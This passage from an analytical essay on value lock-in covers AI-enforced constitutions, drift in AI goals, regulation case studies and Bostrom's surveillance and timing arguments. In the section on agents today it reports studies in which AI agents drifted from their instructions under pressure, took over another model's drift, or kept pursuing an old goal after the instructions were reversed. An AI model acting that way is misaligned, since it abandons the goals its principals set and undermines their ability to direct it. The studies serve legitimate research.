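This works only if somebody regularly compares the copies and repairs the bad ones. Otherwise they go on failing, and after about 69 years any given copy is more likely to be corrupt than sound. From then on, adding copies makes the vote less reliable. Here is the chance that most copies are corrupt at the end of a period without repairs, or at any yearly check during a period with them:

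| Copies | 1 year | 100 years, no repairs | 100 years, yearly repairs | A million years, yearly repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 63% | 63% (nothing to repair it from) | Almost certain |
| 3 | 0.03% | 70% | 2.9% | Almost certain |
| 5 | 0.001% | 74% | 0.1% | Almost certain |
| 11 | Under 0.0001% | 82% | Under 0.0001% | 0.04% |

Real archives lose data in much the same way. Baker, Shah and colleagues point out in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* that a lot of damage is silent. Part of a disk can become unreadable without anyone knowing until they try to read it, and the average item in a large archive is rarely read. Better hardware helps less than one might expect. In their example, a drive that costs fourteen times as much reduces errors over five years from eight to six. They recommend finding faults quickly, automating repairs and making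 the copies as independent of one another as possible.

Independence is the hardest of these to achieve. When the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, a second centre across the river took over. But staff couldn't reach it through the chaos in the streets, and eventually it couldn't keep running unattended. If an event that corrupted every copy at once had even a one-in-100,000 chance of happening each year, eleven copies would almost certainly be lost within a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would therefore spread copies across the Earth, and later across space, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could remove them all.

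Even a perfect record of an institution's values can leave people unsure how to apply them. Suppose a constitution says that the majority decides, and people later learn to copy their minds. The text might not settle whether someone who makes a thousand copies of herself gets a thousand votes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman compare this to the Bible, since nobody can ask its writers about technologies they never imagined. Their solution is to store a mind that understands the values, either an emulation of a human brain or an AGI that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with the founders. When a new kind of case came up, the institution would run the stored mind and ask it.

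### Keeping AI systems faithful

The stored mind would have to answer honestly, and other AI systems would have to act on its answers. That requires solving the alignment problem, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think solving an easier version would be enough, since human-level AI would suffice. A dominant institution could also forbid rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive, and it could examine one system at great length before trusting it. If nobody solves even this easier version, they think misaligned AI is more likely to rule the world than ordinary human politics is to continue.

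A system that is faithful to its original values at first may later change. Error correction protects it from hardware faults, but not from changes that happen when everything works properly. A useful AI also has to learn. People seem to store their values as a mixture of habits and intuitions, so learning sometimes alters what they want, and AGI might be similar. A goal also depends on the concepts used to state it. For example, a new understanding of what counts as a person could change what a duty to protect people requires.

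Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several ways to counter this drift. The institution could frequently reset its systems to a thoroughly tested state. Before an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief each differently and let them argue. It could give the same job to several systems and follow the majority. It could also use systems that have learned little to supervise those that have learned a lot.

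Voting removes only random drift. If a new argument persuades every copy, they will all vote for the change, and the institution has to decide whether they have drifted or learned something. One test is to give an old version a fair summary of what the new version wants and see whether it objects. But an objection wouldn't prove drift. A slave owner in 1750 would probably have objected to a fair summary of modern law, and the old version may object only because it hasn't heard the argument.

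An institution that feared drift enough could refuse to consider the argument. It could use weak AI systems to recognise troublesome ideas and keep them from everyone else, and it could stop research in philosophy. It could even halt technology, so that nobody ever faced a situation the founders hadn't considered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that even incoherent values could survive this way. If philosophical reflection leads every mind to much the same conclusions, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep very different values. But halting technology too early could leave a civilisation unable to escape the Earth before the planet's end. Resetting minds might also be a serious wrong if they can suffer. And a ban on new ideas would end much experimentation, even if the values it protected were good.

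### What happens to AI agents today

AI agents already drift from their goals over much shorter periods. *Technical Report* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) found that every agent tested drifted further from its instructions in long tasks that required it to adapt while under pressure to pursue something else. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged it to cut emissions instead. All except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, kept to the goal for thirty rounds, apart from minor fluctuations.

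Menon and colleagues then had newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for thirty rounds. The newer models received the correct instructions and the full record of what GPT-4o-mini had done. Several continued its drift, and some appeared to know the right goal but still pursued it badly. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drifting across such tests. In another test, the researchers reversed the instructions partway through, and two of the models consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

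A trading game of a few dozen rounds is weak evidence about AGI over a million years, and the effect varied considerably when Menon and colleagues tried a simulated emergency room. But the results suggest that resetting to a clean system may achieve little if that system then has to read the record of the one that drifted. A supervisor can hardly do its job without reading some of that record.

Values could also drift when one AI system builds the next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems will never help it trample on other states. One possibility is that each system would help build a successor only if the successor carried the same guarantee. Steering one system is already difficult, and steering a long line of them would presumably be harder. Even if each handover had a 99.9% chance of success, the guarantee would have only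 a 37% chance of surviving a thousand handovers. The method would also probably suppress people's ability to modify an AI's goals, an ability many regard as necessary for preventing accidents, and somebody could use it to lock in bad principles as well as good ones.

### Preventing disruption

Even a faithful institution might be destroyed from outside. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters pose an existential risk of about one in 10,000 this century. At that rate the risk would reach 63% over a million years, so an institution meant to last that long has to be hardier than humanity. They think it could be. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions endanger humanity mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun and kills crops, but machines that run on nuclear power don't need crops and wouldn't be affected by pandemics either. Changes in the sun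 will probably kill all complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, but by then the institution could have spread to other stars.

When considering human opponents, they assume that the institution already dominates the world and has enough loyal AI systems to outnumber any rebels. It would mainly need to stop others from building rival weapons or institutions, and from settling regions of space beyond its control. Their main doubt here is about computer security, because a single hack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

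Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident about storage and protection from disruption but less certain about faithfulness, which includes both alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but can't show that they have ruled out every source of drift. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

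They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve it by stagnating completely. Setting aside the danger of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, but that the arguments fairly robustly support only a probability of at least 20%. Stability over the longest periods is therefore quite uncertain, but a dynamist has reason to worry about lock-in anyway, since a million years of stagnation would be bad enough.

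### A constitution that AGI enforces

MacAskill's Forethought essay describes one way a dominant country or alliance could lock in a constitution. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. The country or alliance would design all police and military AI to obey the constitution, to consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear, and to stop anyone from building armed AI that isn't loyal to the constitution. It would also keep copies of the AGI in several places, and reload the original to check the enforcers as they learn and change. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

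The same machinery could protect free speech or forbid it. Much would depend on whether the founders included a way to amend the text and whether their AGI interpreted it generously. Madison and Hamilton's constitution protected slavery, which Americans later abolished by amendment. The machinery also wouldn't need a single world power. MacAskill thinks two countries could bind themselves by treaty in much the same way, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey it.

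Values might stop changing without any enforcement. MacAskill credits the physicist Max Planck with the idea that science usually progresses because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. Moral progress may work the same way. If so, it could stop once people can choose the moral views of their children and of the AIs they create, because no generation would grow up to find its parents' morals shocking. A believer might also alter his own mind to make his faith immune to all evidence, and social pressure might lead everyone in some communities to do something similar.

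This possibility is awkward for dynamists because it could come about through free choices. Caplan expected that parents who could select their children's traits would want many different things, which would preserve some variety. But families with different, unshakeable creeds would disagree without being able to change one another's minds.

### Hanson's objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) responded to an earlier version of this case in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He first objected that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, he wrote, but "it consistently rots".

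Organisations change partly because new people join them. The proposed cures for drift offer a reasonable reply, since an institution could staff itself with AI systems that it regularly reset. The point about software is harder to dismiss. A program usually stops working because its surroundings have changed, even if its code is intact, and somebody then has to edit it. An AGI institution could avoid such edits by keeping its surroundings fixed, but that would again require technology to halt. Otherwise it would have to keep updating its systems, and Hanson can fairly ask why their values would be the one part that never changed. He sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module. The cures that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose don't require one, but nobody has tested them on anything like AGI.

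Hanson's second objection is that a power with stable values would still have to take over the world. The only scenario he thought remotely adequate was a "foom", in which one AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone else combined, and he was sceptical of that. Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* that if AI automated science, a lead of a few months could be equivalent to several centuries of ordinary progress. That would support MacAskill's view that a short lead might be decisive. But Karnofsky's argument still depends on extremely rapid change, so it won't persuade many people who share Hanson's doubts about a foom.

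A better reply is that nobody has to secure permanent power all at once. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". At that rate, 17 terms would cover more than a million years. If each term had a 95% chance of success, the regime would have a 42% chance of completing them all, and with a 99% chance each, about 84%. The leaders could therefore begin with quite modest technology, though this doesn't explain how they gained power over the world.

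Karnofsky accepts that competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, but he doesn't think it would necessarily keep the future open. If advanced societies had to compete forever, the most aggressive and hardest-working beings might come to populate most of the galaxy and do little except strive for resources. The details would vary, but the result would be broadly predictable. He contrasts this with "true dynamism", in which later events remain unpredictable and important. He thinks people might have to preserve this dynamism deliberately.

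Hanson's third objection is that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that aliens are most likely to upset an otherwise stable society, and they also expect any meeting to be billions of years away. This is a strong objection to claims that lock-in could last trillions of years, though a civilisation might keep its territory if defence is easier than attack, but it hardly affects claims about millions of years. In the toy model, halving the yearly risk of a closure that lasts a billion years would still justify losing very nearly half of all experiments.

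### A future divided among groups

Lock-in could also be partial, with some places or institutions fixed and others open. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests that different groups might divide up space and run their territories according to very different values. A star system could be much easier to defend than to attack, because attackers would have to reach it across light years, while defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Each group might then keep its original share indefinitely. Forethought considers some kind of lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

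A dynamist would consider a partial lock-in much less bad than a total one. Some societies could keep experimenting while others stood still, and the future would be even more open if people could leave the closed ones. But the open part might shrink, because, as Karnofsky points out, a society opposed to lock-in keeps getting new chances to change its mind, whereas a few years in favour of lock-in could be enough to make it permanent.

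If a hundred separate societies each had a 0.1% chance every year of closing for good, a single society would stay open for a thousand years on average, and the last of the hundred would close after about 5,200. Having a hundred societies would therefore keep the future open only about five times as long as having one. The future could stay open much longer if open societies founded new ones faster than existing ones closed. But they would eventually run out of places to found them if every star system had an owner who could hold it forever.

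### Feedback between models and users

Beliefs might also become fixed without anyone choosing them. AI models learn from what people write, people adopt some ideas from the models' output, and later models learn from what those people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes her own imperfect measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, which it has put together from the users' estimates. She treats the AI as an independent source, so she unknowingly counts her own earlier opinion again. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. Every time an old belief travels from the users to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by

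(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this is no more than 1, everybody eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, old beliefs gain weight faster than new measurements can, and in the simulations the group becomes confident of a wrong answer. With a hundred users, weights just above 0.1 in each direction are enough. (More users don't automatically make this worse, because people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group.)

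This model describes an absorbing state only if nobody ever becomes more sceptical of the AI. If people later gave the AI so little weight that the product fell below 1 and stayed there, the same equations would make the old beliefs fade, and new measurements would bring everyone back towards the truth.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small language model played a hundred people whose opinions on four topics came from a Reddit debating forum. One topic was whether population decline would be good for future generations. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that they treated as an expert, though it only summarised their own opinions. On every topic, they converged near one extreme or the other. But they had no new evidence to consider, and the researchers had told them how far to trust the authority, so real people might be much harder to convince.

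Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in nearly 840,000 conversations that about 167,000 users had with OpenAI's models over a year. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards on all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the feedback theory predicts. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers describe this as early evidence and aren't certain why the drops occurred.

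A narrower range of topics over one year does not show that a belief could last a million years. Users can still check facts, talk to one another and stop trusting a chatbot. The loop would matter more if it narrowed people's values shortly before they gained the power to make them permanent. An AGI-enforced constitution, or the ability to choose children's moral views, might then preserve whatever opinions were common at the time, including some that had spread only because people kept hearing their own views repeated back.

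## How far regulation can close the future

The argument's fourth premise is that regulation slows or narrows experiment but is reversible. Opponents often reply that regulation's harm is irreversible too, which can mean several things. A patient may die while waiting for a drug, and approving it later won't help her. A rule may be so hard to repeal that it outlasts its purpose by decades. Or a rule may end all further experiment, so that nobody can ever discover it was a mistake.

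Most complaints about regulation concern lost lives or rules that fail to adapt. Andreessen wrote in his manifesto that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". Postrel objected to rules that assume technology and tastes will never change. The argument from catastrophe concerns a different harm, the end of all experimentation. A rule can kill people and outlive its purpose while leaving the survivors free to repeal it, so both sides may be right about the harm they describe, though that doesn't settle which harm is worse.

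### Four rules that people relaxed

In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes one kind as giving bacteria new types of resistance genes, and the other as linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids (small loops of DNA found in bacteria). Every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules.

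The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research in July 1976. The most dangerous experiments needed laboratories with airlocks and showers. Some experiments required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Within a few years experience had shown that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH rapidly relaxed the guidelines in the early 1980s. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH for most of this period, later wrote a memoir about it. In the foreword, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that this caution delayed the research by two or three years at most.

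The ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States has lasted much longer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced it in 1973, after its test flights angered people on the ground. Researchers couldn't say how loud a sonic boom was acceptable, so the agency limited speed instead of noise. President Trump ordered the ban's repeal in June 2025. A year later, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (FAA, 2026) proposed letting aircraft exceed the speed of sound if the pressure from any boom stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface.

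US federal policy on AI changed much faster. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The European Union has postponed parts of its AI Act without repealing them. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026 and were the first formal amendments to the 2024 act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that requirements for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Requirements for AI safety components in products covered by separate EU safety laws will apply from August 2028. The amendments also tightened the law in places, for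 example by banning "nudifier" apps, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

### What made the changes possible

An election was enough to end Biden's order. The DNA guidelines changed because of evidence, much of which came from research that the guidelines themselves allowed. They also weren't law, so the NIH could revise them without asking Congress. European lawmakers postponed the requirements because the technical standards that companies would need weren't ready, and they didn't need new evidence about the dangers of AI to do so.

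Repealing the supersonic ban required both evidence and a willing president. In 1973 the FAA kept the power to authorise individual test flights, partly so that future aircraft could show that a boom need not reach the ground. Boom Supersonic showed this on 10 February 2025. At the right height and speed, and in suitable weather, the atmosphere bends the shock wave away before it reaches the surface. Trump issued his order four months later.

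It also helped that one country could act alone. After 2020 the FAA set aside its own supersonic standards to work on common ones through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO doesn't expect to finish its standard for quieter booms until 2031, and the FAA decided not to wait.

No court overturned any of the four rules, though courts do strike down others. The list shows several ways people can relax a rule, and a rule would have to block all of them to become permanent. Because it includes only rules that were relaxed, the list can't show how often people relax rules in general.

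### Stubborn rules and missing experiments

A dynamist could fairly reply that 52 years is a long time to wait for an order to repeal the ban. The FAA asked for information about future supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed noise limits for them in 1990, and withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research. The 2025 order didn't end the ban at once either, and in late August 2026 DLA Piper (2026) still described the new rule as pending. The FAA doesn't expect anyone to seek certification for an aircraft under that rule alone, because the agency has yet to set limits on takeoff and landing noise. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, the final noise standards are due in June 2027.

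Rules also create groups with an interest in keeping them. A company that has paid to comply may want newcomers to pay too, and an oversight body has staff, habits and a purpose. In 1980 and 1981 there were serious proposals to abolish the committee that oversaw recombinant DNA research, and some of the people behind the proposals had organised the Asilomar conference, which had called for the committee. The NIH kept it, and it later took on the review of gene therapy. In 1996 a later NIH director tried to abolish it. Walters, a member for three terms, valued the committee because it worked in public, while the FDA reviewed gene therapies behind closed doors, so its survival isn't proof that it served only itself.

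The process for changing a rule also matters. The DNA guidelines allowed for amendments, but Walters thinks they lacked a clear procedure for amending them promptly. Proposals to revise the guidelines could therefore look like attempts to break them. By 1979 Maxine Singer, an early advocate of caution, worried that the committee had become "ponderous".

The experiments a rule prevents are also hard to see. Nobody knows what engineers would have designed after 1973 if they could have sold supersonic aircraft for routes across America. The loss may be small, since Concorde could fly supersonically over the ocean and never found much of a market. But the ban over land also reduced the incentive to develop anything better. People under the flight path know the noise they want to avoid, so they have more reason to campaign than passengers who have never had a faster flight.

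Sometimes a rule prevents the experiments that would show whether it is needed. Fredrickson complained that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", but enough research continued for the evidence to appear anyway.

Even rules that people can repeal may close off a great deal if they accumulate. Suppose a country adds one rule a year, and each prevents 0.1% of the experiments that the other rules still allow. The long-run result depends on how long an average rule lasts:

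| Average life of a rule | Rules in force in the long run | Experiments prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 10 | 1% |
| 50 years | 50 | 4.9% |
| 500 years | 500 | 39% |
| For ever | No limit | Nearly all, eventually |

If nobody ever repealed a rule, less than 1% of experiments would be left after 5,000 years, even though no single rule did much harm. This is probably the dynamist's best objection to the fourth premise, because it doesn't require any regulator to be foolish or malicious. Better repeal procedures could largely meet this objection. A country with 500 old rules could recover most of the lost experiments in a few years if it had an effective way to review those rules.

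### Lives lost to delay

Repealing a regulation cannot help people who have already died. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, delaying it by a year would mean tens of millions more deaths.

Against this, Bostrom sets the chance that a later launch would be safer. His simplest timing model starts with a probability p₀ that launching now would kill everyone, and safety work reduces this probability at a rate r. People face a yearly risk of dying of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The wait that gives people now alive the longest average life is

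(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no wait at all if this comes out negative. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. On Bostrom's assumptions about life expectancy, the best wait is then about eight months if the initial risk is 20%, and a little over nine years if it is 50%. If the risk is 5%, they should launch at once.

These results depend heavily on a simplification. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. In a world of a little over eight billion people, that would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times as many as his own daily figure implies. Many people alive today are young and won't die for decades. At the actual death rate of about 0.75% a year, the best wait with an initial risk of 20% is about eleven years instead of eight months, or slightly less if we allow for people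 getting older. (His figure of 97% for the highest acceptable risk isn't affected, because it depends only on average lifespans.)

So short delays would lead to many deaths, but less than a third as many as the timing model assumes. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances. But Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

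A long enough delay could look like a catastrophe to people now alive. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom considered a smooth transition to a posthuman world that took eighty years. Without a breakthrough in extending life or preserving the dead, almost everyone alive at the start would miss that world. He wrote that this would count as a major existential risk if we defined a desirable future by the interests of people who already exist, but he didn't try to settle whether we should. Someone who does would see little difference between those lost lives and a closed future. A dynamist who values openness for its own sake would still see a difference, because the next generation could go on experimenting.

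### When a rule becomes permanent

A ban becomes an absorbing state only if it leaves people no way out. It would have to cover the whole world, enforce itself, permit no exit and suppress the evidence against it. Each of these conditions removes something that has helped people change rules in the past, or could have:

| Way out | Example | What would remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New evidence | DNA research in contained laboratories, and the 2025 test flight | A ban on tests and on publishing unwelcome results |
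| New leaders | The end of Biden's AI order | Enforcement that continues whoever is in office |
| A country that acts alone | The FAA's decision not to wait for an international standard | A ban that covers the whole world |
| Leaving | Scientists moving away from a city that bans their work | A ban that nobody can withdraw from or escape |

The last example nearly happened in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban on recombinant DNA research that would have applied to both Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The ban would have seriously inconvenienced the universities' biologists, but they could have worked elsewhere.

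Losing the last way out matters far more than losing any of the others. If each of the four ways out independently had a 2% chance of ending a ban in any year, the ban would last about 13 years on average. With only one left, it would last 50 years on average, and with none it would be permanent.

Ordinary regulation comes nowhere near this, and a national ban on AI wouldn't either. A worldwide ban might. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares several kinds of pause. If a leading company pauses voluntarily, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and an international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because tight enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue. But with weak enforcement, work would go on in secret or in the least cooperative countries. The feature that would make a world ban effective would therefore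 also make it hard to end. (Enforcement might require surveillance of everyone, which raises problems of its own.)

A ban could become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom describes how people might keep putting off the launch, as a swimmer does with getting into cold water. The people in charge might also be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, by which time their successors might prefer to wait as well. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he is more worried about a single dominant power or an international body with broad discretion. An expiry date would at least force such a body to decide again whether to keep the ban.

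A permanent ban on AI would probably have to spread to other fields. If computers and algorithms kept improving, people might eventually be able to build superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware, which no inspector could monitor. The global ban that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) would also cover research into better AI algorithms and the computing infrastructure behind advanced AI. They propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they still seem to want people to build superintelligence after a very long delay. Whether such a ban closed the future would depend on whether a later generation could actually end the treaty.

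### Stagnation as an existential catastrophe

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom uses "crunch" for existential catastrophes in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses its chance to become posthuman. A world government that nobody can overthrow would be one example, as would any other "static social equilibrium" that permanently stopped technological progress. A worldwide dark age that eventually ended would not count.

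A permanent worldwide ban on advanced technology would therefore be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survived, under the same definition people use to argue for AI regulation. Postrel would object to such a ban even if she had no interest in a posthuman future, because it would permanently stop people from trying most new things and from correcting the mistake of the ban itself.

It is less clear whether a permanent ban on a single technology closes the future. A ban on nerve gas closes off very little that anyone wants to explore. Banning superintelligence might keep humanity from reaching most of its potential in Bostrom's sense, if there is no other way to get the longer lives and larger minds he hopes for. But people might still be free to experiment with medicine, art and ways of living together, and Postrel would then presumably consider the ban a serious restriction but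 not the end of an open future.

Bostrom thought in 2002 that a crunch was much less likely than sudden extinction and shouldn't dominate people's thinking. But he added that the danger would deserve a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially. A worldwide ban on advanced technology would meet that condition as soon as it took effect.

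## Whether the argument proves too much

An argument proves too much if its reasoning would equally establish conclusions that its defenders reject. One way to test for this is to apply the same reasoning to a different remedy and see whether something unacceptable follows. Much the same reasoning as in the argument for reducing AI risk could be used to defend even a permanent worldwide ban on advanced technology, on the grounds that extinction would be worse, which suggests that the argument may prove too much.

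In its simplest form, the argument is that a certain measure makes it less likely that some event will permanently end all experimentation. The measure prevents some experiments, but losing some is better than losing all, so anyone who values experimentation should support it. The same argument could be made for an independent audit, a camera worn by every person, a race to dominate the world, a ban on anything with the slightest chance of causing disaster, or an all-out effort to speed up technology.

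The argument's sixth premise should exclude such remedies, since it covers only measures that don't create an absorbing state themselves. Taken literally, though, it excludes almost everything, because nearly every serious measure has some chance of going permanently wrong.

### World surveillance and world government

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't uninvent a technology once they have it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

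Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could hardly have kept this secret, because explaining the danger to other physicists would have spread the idea. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the punishment. At today's population, that would be over 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city.

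The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and nothing reliably stops states from endangering one another. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way.

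A general solution would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In Bostrom's illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send a drone or the police. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP.

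Bostrom claims only that his hypothesis provides a reason for such powers, which other reasons may outweigh, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He grants that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. In terms close to Postrel's, he warns that if a bad ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

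But he also argues that waiting is risky. A dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, so the system might have to exist beforehand. He acknowledges that building it means risking "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests reducing this risk by requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system. He thinks some extra risk of totalitarianism might still be worth accepting.

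Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. This definition matters to a dynamist because people could recover from either disaster and go on experimenting, even though either would be worse than anything in modern history. (Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, but uses the lower bar for most of the paper.) World surveillance might therefore prevent a recoverable disaster by creating a regime that people could never remove.

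Toner calls this probably her "least favorite existential risk paper of all time". When people ask how else she would deal with black balls, she replies that if they are real, humanity is probably doomed anyway. She adds that many inventions are more like dark grey balls, whose danger depends on the society that pulls them out. She complains that AI safety thinkers rarely consider how bad their solutions would be in a world without black balls.

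A calculation shows why that complaint matters. Suppose a surveillance system would stop a black ball 80% of the time, but has a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny whether or not a black ball exists. If a black ball would end all experiment for good, the system lowers the total risk of that outcome only if the chance that one exists is above about 12%. If only a quarter of such disasters would be permanent, the chance must be above about 49%.

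In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, which he quotes in a post for Econlib, Caplan warns that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat". He bases this partly on the history of poverty, in which countries that waged total war on the problem often starved while countries that did nothing often grew rich. He also claims in the chapter that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters, but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. That would be a poor combination against black balls, which people have to recognise early. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government couldn't "vote with their feet", since they would have nowhere to go.

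Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, goes further and argues that a world surveillance state would probably raise existential risk overall. To do its job it would first have to keep power, so it would crush dissent and block inventions that might create rival elites. It would also have good reasons to develop dangerous weapons itself. A state with the power to solve a problem may still not solve it, and he points out that governments subsidise farming and fossil fuels even though this does harm within their own borders. The system would also need an AI that watched everyone and could summon armed police, which would be dangerous if the AI were misaligned.

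Tabarrok overstates Bostrom's position by suggesting that even a small credence in the hypothesis would require surveillance of everyone on Earth. Bostrom says this about a particular case, in which one malicious use of a biological technology could kill billions. But Tabarrok's doubts about how a surveillance state would behave apply in that case too.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) offer some historical evidence in *Democratising Risk*, where they use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of using emergency powers to reassert their authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions broadly underpin the country's surveillance network. The threat of nuclear war led the US to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found more deaths where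 executives used more emergency powers, after allowing for the disaster's size and severity. These examples show that exceptional measures can outlast an emergency and do harm. They don't show that such measures become permanent, and some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers lapsed in 2020.

### Racing to prevent a rival's lock-in

Bostrom notes that his hypothesis allows for one superpower becoming dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else, so it doesn't require a world government that everyone has agreed to. Some people in AI policy want their own side to get ahead for a related reason, which is to stop a rival from making its rule permanent.

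Leopold Aschenbrenner co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. According to the summary in 80eight's *What the future looks like with AI*, he reasons that obedient robot soldiers and police could make a dictator's power permanent, so the West has to reach superintelligence first.

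Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more careful case, though it too starts from the worry that AI could replace a regime's human enforcers. Anthropic wants the US to tighten export controls on advanced chips and stop Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their output. These measures might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" for democracies. Anthropic rejects the idea that the AI race has a finish line and asks for a near-term lead, not permanent supremacy. But the company has also used stronger language. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025), its head of national security policy, discussed how to ensure that American developers "remain dominant".

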